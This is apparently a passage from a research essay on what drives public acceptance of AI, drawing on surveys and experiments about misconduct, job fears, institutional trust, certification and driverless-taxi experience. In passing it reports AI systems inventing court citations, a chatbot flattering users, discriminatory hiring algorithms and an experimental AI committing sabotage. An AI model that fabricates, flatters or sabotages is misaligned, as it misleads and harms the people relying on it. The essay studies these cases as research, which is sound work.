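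But outrage depends on whether people think someone meant to do wrong and deserves punishment, while acceptance depends on whether they expect the system to do harm again. People don't want to drive a car whose brakes fail, even though they aren't angry with it. Similarly, an algorithm that rejects women's job applications may cause little anger and still lose its users, particularly if a company runs the same software in every branch.

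In one experiment by Manoli and colleagues, participants judged Ezal slightly less harshly after the sabotage when Ezal was an AI than when Ezal was human (5.17 compared with 5.58), but only the AI's sabotage harmed the reputation of its whole group.

Lower outrage may even reduce acceptance. People can feel that the problem is over when a company dismisses a hiring manager who discriminated, but if an algorithm discriminates and nobody seems to be at fault, they may conclude that nobody will be held accountable for the next case. In the American study of 100 uses, reduced accountability predicted rejection of AI in organisations, but no experiment here tests whether a lack of outrage leads people to conclude that nobody will be held accountable.

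Bigman and colleagues' finding about good conduct is more directly relevant to the ethical view. A company's reputation improved less when its algorithms reduced gender inequality than when its employees did. People seem to discount a machine's good motives as well as its bad ones. Machines may therefore gain less than humans from good conduct, but this doesn't show that they lose more from misconduct than they gain from good conduct, since people reacted less strongly to machines than to humans in both cases.

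### Polls before and after real incidents

AI systems misbehaved publicly on several occasions in 2025 and 2026, and polls taken before and after such an incident could show whether the effects in these experiments extend to the public. The large surveys described earlier can't isolate the effect of any one incident. Ipsos and Pew ask their questions months or a year apart, and in the meantime people also read about layoffs, new products and elections, and many start using AI themselves.

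Between the 2025 and 2026 Ipsos surveys, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell by four points. The share who felt nervous also fell slightly, although the countries surveyed were not quite the same. Misconduct could explain the first change, but then it is unclear why it didn't also make people more nervous.

A better method is to take a survey already under way when the news breaks and compare people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. This works only if the two groups are similar and few other events happen in between. Even then, with 1,000 people in each group, a shift would have to be about six percentage points for the poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A scandal that turned 3% of the public against AI would probably go undetected, and several such scandals could lower acceptance a good deal before any one of them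 showed up clearly.

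## Would better-behaved AI ease fears about jobs?

An AI that always behaves well can still put people out of work. A hospital could replace its appointment clerks with a system that never lies, treats every patient fairly and asks for help when it is unsure, and the clerks would still lose their jobs. A system that refused any work a person could do would spare their jobs, but no hospital would buy it.

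Better-behaved AI could even add to fears about jobs. A law firm whose AI invents court cases has to pay a junior lawyer to check every citation. If the AI stops inventing them, the firm may no longer need that lawyer.

Workers who use AI more, and so see more of what it can do, are more afraid of losing their jobs to it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed 25,146 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The figure was 25% for those who used it at work and 18% for those who didn't. Among users in similar occupations, it was 3.2 percentage points higher for every extra ten hours of use per week. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for tasks such as programming and mathematics,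 while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing.

Hartley and colleagues found no significant change in layoffs or job adverts in the occupations most exposed to AI, so these workers were probably not reacting to job losses around them. The researchers think people become afraid when they watch AI do a central part of their job. But a programmer who already fears being replaced may also use AI more to keep up.

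People can fear that AI will take jobs and still accept it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which 2,357 American adults rated a sample of 940 occupations. They supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% when they imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. They opposed automating a few occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was. With so many occupations in the survey, participants were nearly always judging someone else's job, and a programmer who welcomes AI cashiers may still dread AI that can program.

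### Job fears and concern in the United States

Pew's June 2026 survey of Americans is the best-known evidence that fear for jobs drives unease about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of the 3,488 adults surveyed expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55%.

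It looks as though the two have risen together, but the figures by age are less tidy.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |
| All adults | 64% | 71% | 51% | 52% |

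Only the youngest group shows a large rise in both pessimism about jobs and concern about AI. Among people aged 50 to 64, pessimism grew slightly while concern fell by nine points. Concern among all adults rose by one point, which is within the margin of error. Most of the growth in concern since 2021 came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when it jumped from 38% to 52%, and Pew Research Center has no figures from its jobs question for those years.

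Even among young adults, a growing dislike of AI could have led them to expect job losses, rather than the other way round. They have other reasons to dislike it, since most of them also think AI will make human connection and creativity harder to find. According to Fortune, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the backlash against AI combines different concerns, including job loss, environmental harm and distrust of technology companies.

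### Experiments on job-loss information

If fear for jobs drives opposition to AI, telling people that AI will take jobs should increase that opposition. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises three early experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that participants remained opposed to trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was a greater threat to jobs.

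UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Zhang and Anil Menon tested forecasts about AI itself. They split 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and a control group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment but did not detectably change their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. If the groups were equally large, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, so any change in policy support was probably small.

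UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that forecasts for nearer dates were no more alarming than the one for 2060. When the researchers examined each date separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. They suggest that it may have seemed more credible.

A larger experiment did find an effect on support for political intervention. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a made-up politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points (a d of about 0.2), and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

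But the pessimistic statement also promised to protect workers, so it did more than inform people about job losses. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, so some of the effect may come just from raising the subject. About 43% of people said they would sign a petition on the issue, but only about 3% did.

People may respond differently when AI threatens their own work. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a video of AI doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The video affected their support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

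Average effects can also hide changes in both directions. When Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about how automation was likely to affect work, they became less worried, but their demand for policies rose or fell depending on what they had believed beforehand. If half the people in a group become five points more favourable to a policy and the other half five points less, the average doesn't change.

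All these experiments measured support for policies, which is only loosely related to accepting AI. Someone can want the government to pay for retraining and still be keen to use AI at work.

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) measured acceptance more directly. About 2,000 American and British managers each watched one of three two-minute videos, which covered AI replacing workers, AI raising productivity or, as a control, the main AI companies. The video about replacing workers lowered managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations and their willingness to advocate it by 0.44. About two-thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the control group's average. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

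These are large effects for a short video, and they show that news of job losses can reduce acceptance of AI among the people who decide whether a team uses it. However, the video may have made managers more cautious in general rather than more protective of jobs, since it also made them less inclined to hire or keep staff, by 0.2 standard deviations. It lowered their opinion of AI's benefits and raised their estimate of its risks, and these changes statistically accounted for about 70% of the drop in intended adoption. Over 70% of managers had felt positive about AI beforehand, which left more room for attitudes to worsen than to improve.

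There is also weak evidence that job fears have little to do with support for regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a seven-country survey that support for regulation did not differ between occupations. The researchers infer that worry about jobs is widely shared, but the result would be the same if people in every occupation wanted regulation for other reasons.

### Job loss as an unfair deal

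Supporters of the ethical view can reply that fear for jobs is itself an ethical complaint, and that people object more to employers laying off staff and keeping the savings than to machines doing the work.

Opinion polls give this some support. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a poll in which the most popular answer to who should own robots and AI systems was that every citizen should own an equal share. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. But respondents preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income, so a share of the money would not fully make up for losing the work.

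People also judge layoffs by the employer's reasons. Knowledge at Wharton's *Outsourcing vs. Offshoring* describes nine studies in which moving jobs abroad provoked a stronger backlash than automating them. The workers lose their jobs either way, so the difference must come from how people see the decision. The studies also suggest that automation is one of the more forgivable reasons for a layoff.

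Other research suggests that many people don't see automation as unfair. In Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Americans surveyed after reading a story about automation did not consider it particularly unfair to workers and thought firms were justified in automating. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), which summarises the research on 940 occupations, attributes resistance to doubts about whether AI can do the work rather than ethical objections about devaluing human labour. However, a British experiment by Jeffrey found that political rhetoric about automation made people more likely to consider the resulting inequality unfair, which increased their support for redistribution.

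If the complaint is about fairness, the employer has to behave better, not the AI. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, reports that some companies are cutting jobs despite the lack of reported gains, and a more honest AI would not prevent those layoffs.

### Cheaper cars and fewer factory workers

Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of whether sharing the gains makes automation more acceptable, reported in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*. In March 2022 they asked about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that a manufacturer's decision to introduce labour-saving technology was fair.

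| What people read | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| Up to 150 workers lose their jobs and the rest accept lower pay | 3.23 |
| Some jobs go, others appear and prices could fall (no figures) | 3.68 |
| Prices stay the same, 150 low-skilled jobs go and no jobs appear | 3.09 |
| Prices halve, 50 low-skilled jobs go and 150 high-skilled jobs appear | 3.60 |

The last two rows come from a part of the experiment that randomly varied prices, jobs and wages. Halving prices raised fairness by 0.33 points on its own, about two-thirds of the gap between the two rows. The change from a net loss of 150 jobs to a net gain of 100, in a firm that started with 400 workers, apparently accounts for only the other third. People seem to have judged the firm more as customers than as fellow workers. They also rated the vague description highest, probably because they imagined a better deal than the one given in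 figures.

The published margins of error imply a standard deviation of about one point, so the gap between the first two rows is a d of about 0.5. That is about twice the effect of the integrity messages on willingness to ride in a driverless car. But Magistro and colleagues measured beliefs about fairness, which may be easier to change than willingness. None of their descriptions changed support for any of eight policies, including a tax on automation.

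The experiment offered workers nothing for the jobs they lost. Retraining was the most popular policy whatever people had read, and JUST Capital reports that 64% of the public expect companies to give advance notice of workforce changes. But people may favour such measures without becoming any more willing to accept the AI. Retraining may also do little to reassure those who are most worried. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that people who saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers tended to prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. None of these experiments compared an employer who consulted or retrained staff with one who did not, so the effect of either on acceptance is unknown.

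In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people whether developers should build five AI systems that would each do a human job, and what would change their minds. Participants mentioned effects on society, such as job loss and over-reliance on AI, in 45% of their answers, and how the system works, which covers its accuracy, bias and respect for privacy, in 43%. One participant supported an AI primary-school teacher but would have opposed it if the purpose were to replace teachers "to save money".

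The two categories are too close to rank, especially as a language model sorted the answers and its labels matched those of human readers least closely for effects on society. But the threat to jobs clearly didn't decide by itself whether people supported an AI. The average ratings imply that 83% supported an AI for technical support and 38% supported the AI teacher, although both would replace people.

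Workers who dislike the idea of using AI mention doubts about its reliability more often than fear of losing their jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked American workers how they envisaged using AI in their daily work, and 28% expressed fear or another negative feeling. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy, capability or reliability, and 23% feared that it would replace them. Better performance would reassure those who distrust AI, but might give those who fear being replaced more reason to worry.

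## Does the conduct of companies and governments matter more than the machine's?

Proof that a bank's chatbot answers truthfully wouldn't settle doubts about the bank or the regulator. The bank could still sell records of the conversations. It could also replace the chatbot next month with one that steers customers towards expensive loans, and if no regulator checks, customers may never find out.

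People can have ethical doubts about an AI system, the company that builds or uses it, or the state that supervises both. Those who distrust the company may see the system's good conduct as a company decision that can be reversed. Those who trust the company or the regulator may accept a system they know nothing about, as most patients accept a medicine without reading the trials.

### Institutions, benefits, risks and knowledge

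In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) compared institutions with other influences on acceptance. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, with some funding from the accountancy group KPMG. Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

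Each respondent answered questions about AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, generative AI or AI in general. The researchers measured trust by asking how willing people were to rely on the AI's output and share information with it, and 46% were willing. They measured acceptance by asking how far people accepted or approved of its use, and 33% reported high or complete acceptance, 39% moderate acceptance, and 28% slight acceptance or none. Relying on output includes taking advice, so these figures do not measure support for autonomous AI.

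The survey gives the ethical view some support. While 65% thought AI systems were accurate and helpful, only 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. But the lower figure may partly reflect fear of hackers, because it combines safety and security with ethics.

Gillespie and colleagues then built a path model, which is a set of linked regressions. The researchers draw an arrow for each influence they think one belief could have on another, then use the data to estimate a coefficient for each arrow. In this model, four groups of beliefs influence trust, and those beliefs and trust all influence acceptance. The group for institutions combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence in companies, governments, universities and healthcare organisations to develop and use AI in the public's interest.

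| Belief | Coefficient for trust | Direct coefficient for acceptance | Total for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and safeguards | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

On the usual reading, people with one standard deviation more faith in institutions have 0.62 standard deviations more trust in AI, if their other beliefs are the same. The last column adds the influence that passes through trust, which has a coefficient of 0.43 for acceptance. For institutions, the total is 0.17 + (0.62 × 0.43) = 0.44.

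Institutions are the strongest predictor of both trust and acceptance, but their lead over expected benefits is much smaller for acceptance. The model explains 79% of the variance in trust and 72% in acceptance.

### What the path model leaves open

A path model can show that a set of assumed causal links is compatible with the data, and how strong each link would be if the assumptions were right. It can't show that they are right, and a model with some of the links reversed might fit equally well. Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from their data, because they measured everything at the same time and relied on people's own reports.

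People who like AI may assume that it is well regulated. About 43% of respondents considered current regulation and safeguards adequate, but only 17% knew of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, so at least a quarter approved of safeguards without knowing of any. Among high earners, 69% considered regulation adequate, compared with 28% of low earners. Rich and poor people in the same country mostly live under the same laws, so their answers probably reflect more than the laws themselves.

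One of the four questions about safeguards was whether there were enough of them to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with the AI. That is close to asking whether the respondent accepts the AI, so it would strengthen the measured link between safeguards and acceptance even if safeguards did not themselves increase acceptance.

Changes over time also count against the idea that safeguards are the main influence on trust. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. The average rating of regulation and safeguards was 4.0 in both years, so a general loss of faith in safeguards doesn't appear to explain the fall in trust.

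The model also doesn't compare institutions with the machine's conduct as explanations of trust, because Gillespie and colleagues counted the belief that AI is safe and ethical as part of trust itself. The 0.62 shows that people with more faith in institutions think better of AI systems, including their ethics. It doesn't show whether institutions or the machine's conduct matter more for acceptance.

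The model also combines companies, governments and the rules, but the published correlations can be used to roughly separate the rules from the organisations. Trust in AI correlates at 0.67 with the perceived adequacy of safeguards and at 0.54 with confidence in organisations, and those two beliefs correlate at 0.51 with each other. A regression based on these figures would give coefficients of 0.53 for safeguards and 0.27 for confidence in organisations. People's opinion of the rules therefore seems to matter about twice as much as their opinion of the organisations, although the question about feeling comfortable probably exaggerates the difference.

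### How far people trust companies and regulators

Regulation can make up for distrust of companies only if people trust the regulator. In advanced economies, 64% of respondents in the 47-country survey had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest, compared with 58% for their government. In emerging economies, the figures were 84% and 65%. Respondents in both groups had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations.

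American governments score particularly badly on net trust, which is the share of people who say that someone can be trusted minus the share who say they cannot. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents a May 2026 Morning Consult poll that asked 1,048 Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly.

| Who uses the AI | Net trust |
|---|---|
| Yourself | +16 |
| Healthcare providers and hospitals | −1 |
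| Your employer | −6 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| Large technology companies | −18 |
| State and local government | −22 |
| The federal government | −28 |

Americans have little faith in their government as either a user or a regulator of AI. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The global average was 54%. People may trust a foreign regulator more than their own. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

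Morning Consult also tracks whether people trust particular brands "to do the right thing". That wording is close to perceived integrity, though some respondents may be thinking of how well the product works. Across ten leading AI brands, average net trust among Americans was +8.5 in April 2026. A few days later, net trust in "AI companies" to use AI responsibly was −14. Someone can like a chatbot and still doubt the industry. On average, 58% of people had no opinion of a given brand, so the brand scores come from a minority.

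Average net trust in the brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5. A broader question shows a clearer decline. The share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Laughlin notes that trust in the brands began to fall as the news covered layoffs attributed to AI, privacy and mental-health incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. These stories involve employers, AI companies, AI systems and people who misuse them, so the timing can't show whose conduct lowered trust.

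Net trust in ChatGPT rose over the year to April 2026 in 12 of the 15 countries with published changes, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. Americans' trust also varies by company. Over the same year, their net trust in Google's Gemini rose six points, while their net trust in xAI fell 5.5.

Low trust can also mean that people have no firm opinion. Only 12% of Americans agreed that the leaders of American AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run these companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Many of them might change their minds if they learned more about how the companies behave.

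### Seals, audits and promises

If people doubt what companies say about themselves, someone else could vouch for their AI. Gillespie and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system, and a large majority agreed with each suggestion. The most popular was a right to keep one's data out of the system (86%), followed by laws or policies on responsible use (84%). Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%. But it is easy to agree with such suggestions, and people are often poor judges of what would change their minds.

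Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited money and to decide how much of €10,000 to let an adviser invest without further approval. One group had an AI adviser and learned nothing about its quality. A second group read that a reliable agency had certified the AI's processes as unbiased. A third read that the AI was formally verified, meaning that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their preferences into account. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

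The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on participants' trust or on how much money they handed over. Their trust changed substantially once they learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed. They evidently gave more weight to the result than to the certificate or the proof, although a single investment can succeed or fail by luck.

The experiment had about 130 people in each group, so it would often miss an effect smaller than d = 0.35. It therefore can't rule out that a certificate works as well as the messages about a driverless car's integrity, which had an effect of 0.26 on willingness to ride.

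Tausch and colleagues describe earlier research as mixed. Seals on shopping websites increased trust in one study, but a recent test of AI certification labels found no effect. The results may differ because a label reassures people only if they start with little trust. In another survey, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser, so certificates may affect people's behaviour less than their survey answers suggest.

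Warnings have slightly clearer effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot that flattered them, with either no label or one of three labels. The table compares the results with those for favourable information.

| What people read about the AI | What the comparison group read | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| An agency had certified it as unbiased | Nothing | Almost none in trust or money entrusted |
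| A mathematical proof guaranteed its behaviour | Nothing | Almost none in trust or money entrusted |
| Guidelines for "trustworthy" AI | Guidelines for "reliable" AI | None detected in willingness to use it |
| It was an AI | Nothing | None detected |
| It flattered users | Nothing | Moral trust −0.18, likelihood of returning −0.15 |
| Flattery could affect users | Nothing | Moral trust −0.16, likelihood of returning −0.11 |

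Even a direct warning lowered moral trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation (d < 0.2), and it did little to reduce the chatbot's influence on people. The warnings seem to have had a larger effect than the certificate, but the experiment on warnings was five times as large, so it could detect smaller effects.

The effect of published ethics principles is less clear. In the closest test, by Dorsch and Deroy, "trustworthy" guidelines did not make readers significantly more likely to think that AI in cars refrains from abusing its advantage over users. But everyone in that experiment read a favourable message, so it can't show whether publishing principles is better than saying nothing.

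People have good reason to discount a company's own principles. If honest and dishonest companies are equally likely to publish them, publication gives no information about which kind a company is. An audit can be more informative. Suppose 90% of honest companies pass it and 30% of dishonest ones do. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a company was honest should raise that to 75% when it passes. But people can draw this conclusion only if they know or believe that dishonest companies usually fail.

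*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits can build trust only if people trust the auditors and companies face consequences for failing. Many people won't know enough to judge whether these conditions are met. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes interviews with professional AI auditors, which suggested that users' trust can fall because auditing methods vary and outsiders know little about them. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels from an unbiased outside authority were the most popular, and one interviewee objected to a system in which everyone could "make up their own label".

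Americans seem to share this suspicion of companies' own claims. In Laughlin's survey, 33% agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risks, while 13% agreed that these companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products.

Regulation has had less direct testing than seals. A suitable experiment would compare willingness to use an AI system between people who were told that a law covers it and people who were told nothing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of proposed rules, but this measured which rules they preferred, not whether rules made AI more acceptable.

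People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Whether governments or technology companies were in charge made a difference of only about three points. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between governments and companies, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies. The purpose of the rules mattered more to people than who would run them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they mainly object to companies policing themselves.

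### Does the maker's character matter if the car is good?

The driverless car survey described earlier could considerably understate how much a manufacturer's integrity matters. Its regression held opinions of the car constant, so the maker's coefficient leaves out any effect that the maker's integrity has by improving those opinions. Suppose each extra point of belief in the maker's integrity raises belief in the car's integrity by half a point. Since the car's integrity has a coefficient of 0.31, each extra point for the maker would add about 0.16 points to willingness through the car, even though the maker's own coefficient is close to zero.

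The follow-up experiment supports this explanation, because messages about the manufacturer's integrity worked about as well as messages about the car's. This is the most direct comparison of a machine's character with a company's. However, the manufacturer was unnamed, so participants had no scandals or good deeds to remember, and a company with a known record could matter more.

The survey result still counts against the stronger claim that people would refuse a car they considered safe and well-behaved because they disliked its maker. Some people do boycott companies they dislike, but nothing in the survey suggests that this is common among potential passengers.

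### Riding in the car and voting to allow it

A voter deciding whether to allow driverless taxis has more reason than a passenger to care whether regulators are competent and honest. A passenger who dislikes one taxi can take another or get out, but a vote to allow them also exposes pedestrians and opens the market to companies that nobody has heard of yet.

In the driverless car experiment, by contrast, integrity messages had similar effects on willingness to ride and support for policies. But the messages didn't mention regulators, whose conduct should matter most to voters.

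Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) did include trust in government in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. They analysed a 2023 survey that asked 1,098 Americans about slowing down AI development and about bans, such as a ban on AI smarter than humans. In the table, a positive coefficient means that people with more trust were more in favour of the restriction.

| Trust in | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
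|---|---|---|
| Governments | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 |

Trust in the systems predicts opposition to restrictions more strongly than trust in the companies does, which suggests that the machine's conduct matters more than the company's. When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to the model, risk became by far the strongest predictor (0.49 for slowing down and 0.59 for bans). The coefficients for trust shrank, and trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans.

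Trust in government seems to reduce acceptance here, whereas trust in institutions went with greater acceptance in the 47-country survey. The difference may arise because some people are more trusting in general. Americans who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI systems (0.62), and in a simple correlation they were less keen than others to slow AI down (−0.28). Trust in government goes with more support for slowing AI only when the regression compares people who have equal trust in companies and AI. Among those people, those who trust government more are more willing to let it intervene.

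*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no link between trust in technology firms or government and agreement that AI requires regulation. Believing that AI requires regulation is a much milder position than supporting a ban, and even AI enthusiasts can hold it.

Bullock and colleagues cite research in Singapore that linked acceptance of autonomous systems to trust in the government's ability to regulate them. This trust may affect whether people accept a government's policy on AI more than it affects whether they like AI. A trusted government could probably win support for allowing driverless taxis, but it might just as easily win support for banning them.

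## Do people accept AI more once they have lived with it?

People may object to autonomous AI mainly because it is new to them. If so, acceptance should grow as they get used to it, whatever companies and regulators do. Greg Brannon of the American Automobile Association (AAA) took a similar view of self-driving cars. He expected "hands-on exposure" in low-risk settings, along with better education, to play a key role in easing fears (Insurance Journal, 2019).

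The effect of experience is hard to study because experience changes several things at once. Someone who takes a driverless taxi to work for a month gets used to the empty driver's seat. They also see that the car stays in its lane, which is evidence of competence, and that it waits for slow pedestrians, which is evidence of good conduct. If they become more willing to ride, any of these could be the reason. They were also probably more willing than most people to begin with, since they chose to book the first ride.

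### More knowledge, less goodwill

*Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans say they know more about AI than they did two years ago, but that their opinion of it has worsened over the past year. The results come from a survey Gallup runs with Bentley University.

| | Earlier survey | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI | 64% (2024) | 70% |
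| Think AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% |

If unfamiliarity were the main problem, opinion should have improved in the last three rows. But 40% of Americans already saw more harm than good in 2023, so opinion improved for two years before it worsened. Steadily growing familiarity can't easily explain that reversal.

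Falling confidence in AI's abilities doesn't explain it either. Since 2023, the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people has fallen by seven percentage points, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice has fallen by five. But about as many Americans consider AI harmful on balance as in 2023.

Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI still tend to accept more of its uses. This can be true even if the public becomes more negative overall as its knowledge of AI grows. Suppose 64% of people know a lot about AI one year, and 25% of them think it does more harm than good, compared with 42% of everyone else. The overall figure is then 31%. The next year, 70% know a lot about AI, but bad news has raised the two figures to 33% and 53%. The overall figure is now 39%, although knowledgeable people are still less negative than everyone else. The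 growth in knowledge alone would have lowered the overall figure by only one point, much less than the bad news raised it.

Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of experience, since someone can become "somewhat knowledgeable" about AI by reading about layoffs without using it. But trust has risen alongside actual use in only some countries. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), ChatGPT's and Gemini's shares of users in Japan each rose by 15.5 percentage points over a year, and trust in them rose too. Americans also found more reasons to use AI, but came to view it less favourably.

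### Knowing less and wanting more

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be keener to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that 64% of 301 people surveyed online predicted this. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

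Their seven studies found the reverse. In six of them, people took a multiple-choice test on AI and reported how much they used AI or would like to use it. For example, 234 undergraduates said how much they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all to submitting its work unchanged. Students who scored higher on the test said they would rely on the chatbot less.

The relationship is modest. Test scores explain about 5% of the variance for the students and from 0.5% to 10% in three of the other studies. These shares are calculated as t² / (t² + degrees of freedom), where t is the published test statistic. For the students, this is 3.62² / (3.62² + 232).

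People who knew more about AI generally considered it more capable and more ethical, and feared it less, yet they were less inclined to use it. This is some evidence against the view that people accept AI more when they think it is ethical. Tully and colleagues attribute the lower interest to a loss of wonder. For example, an AI that writes a love poem seems more magical to people who don't know how it does so.

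The last study, with 1,006 people, supports this explanation. People who knew more about AI were less keen than others on using it for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humour, but keener on using it for tasks that need only qualities such as logic. Teaching the public about AI might therefore reduce support for an AI therapist and increase support for an AI accountant.

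One of the seven studies compared 27 countries instead of individuals, and it is weaker evidence. It measured receptivity with an Ipsos survey, so it partly repeats the contrast between wary rich countries and keener poor ones. Adjusting for each country's level of development reduced the association by about 40%.

*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study that asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. The overall result held, but it came mainly from less familiar tools, such as image generators and health apps, which 65% to 78% of participants had never used. For these tools, the predicted share of people who had never used one was 50% at very low test scores and 82% at very high scores (two standard deviations below and above the average). For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the share rose only from 27% to 35%, and that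 link was statistically significant only when the analysis included the original study's control variables.

So people who know little about AI may be more willing to try an unfamiliar tool, but not much more willing to use the one everybody knows. This is still evidence against the idea that people are wary of AI because they know little about it. But knowledge isn't the same as experience, since a regular passenger in driverless taxis may know nothing about how they work. The studies also covered tools that mostly assist people rather than act alone.

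### Riders, neighbours and everyone else

Driverless taxis are a better test, because their passengers depend on a machine's decisions for their safety. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides most of these rides in the United States.

Three surveys compared people who had ridden in a driverless car with people who had not. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 people in February and March 2026. The market research company J.D. Power (2024) also looked separately at people who had never ridden in one but lived in a city with driverless taxis.

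| | Have ridden | Have not ridden, live in a city with driverless taxis | Have not ridden, nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very comfortable riding (Bishop) | 40% | not reported | 5% |
| Comfortable riding alone (Batur and Pendyala) | 72% | not reported | 21% |
| Confident when riding (J.D. Power) | 76% | 34% | 20% |

These are some of the largest differences in the research on accepting AI, but the riders chose to ride. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 or over, and men were more than twice as likely as women. Men and the younger group were also more comfortable with the cars in general.

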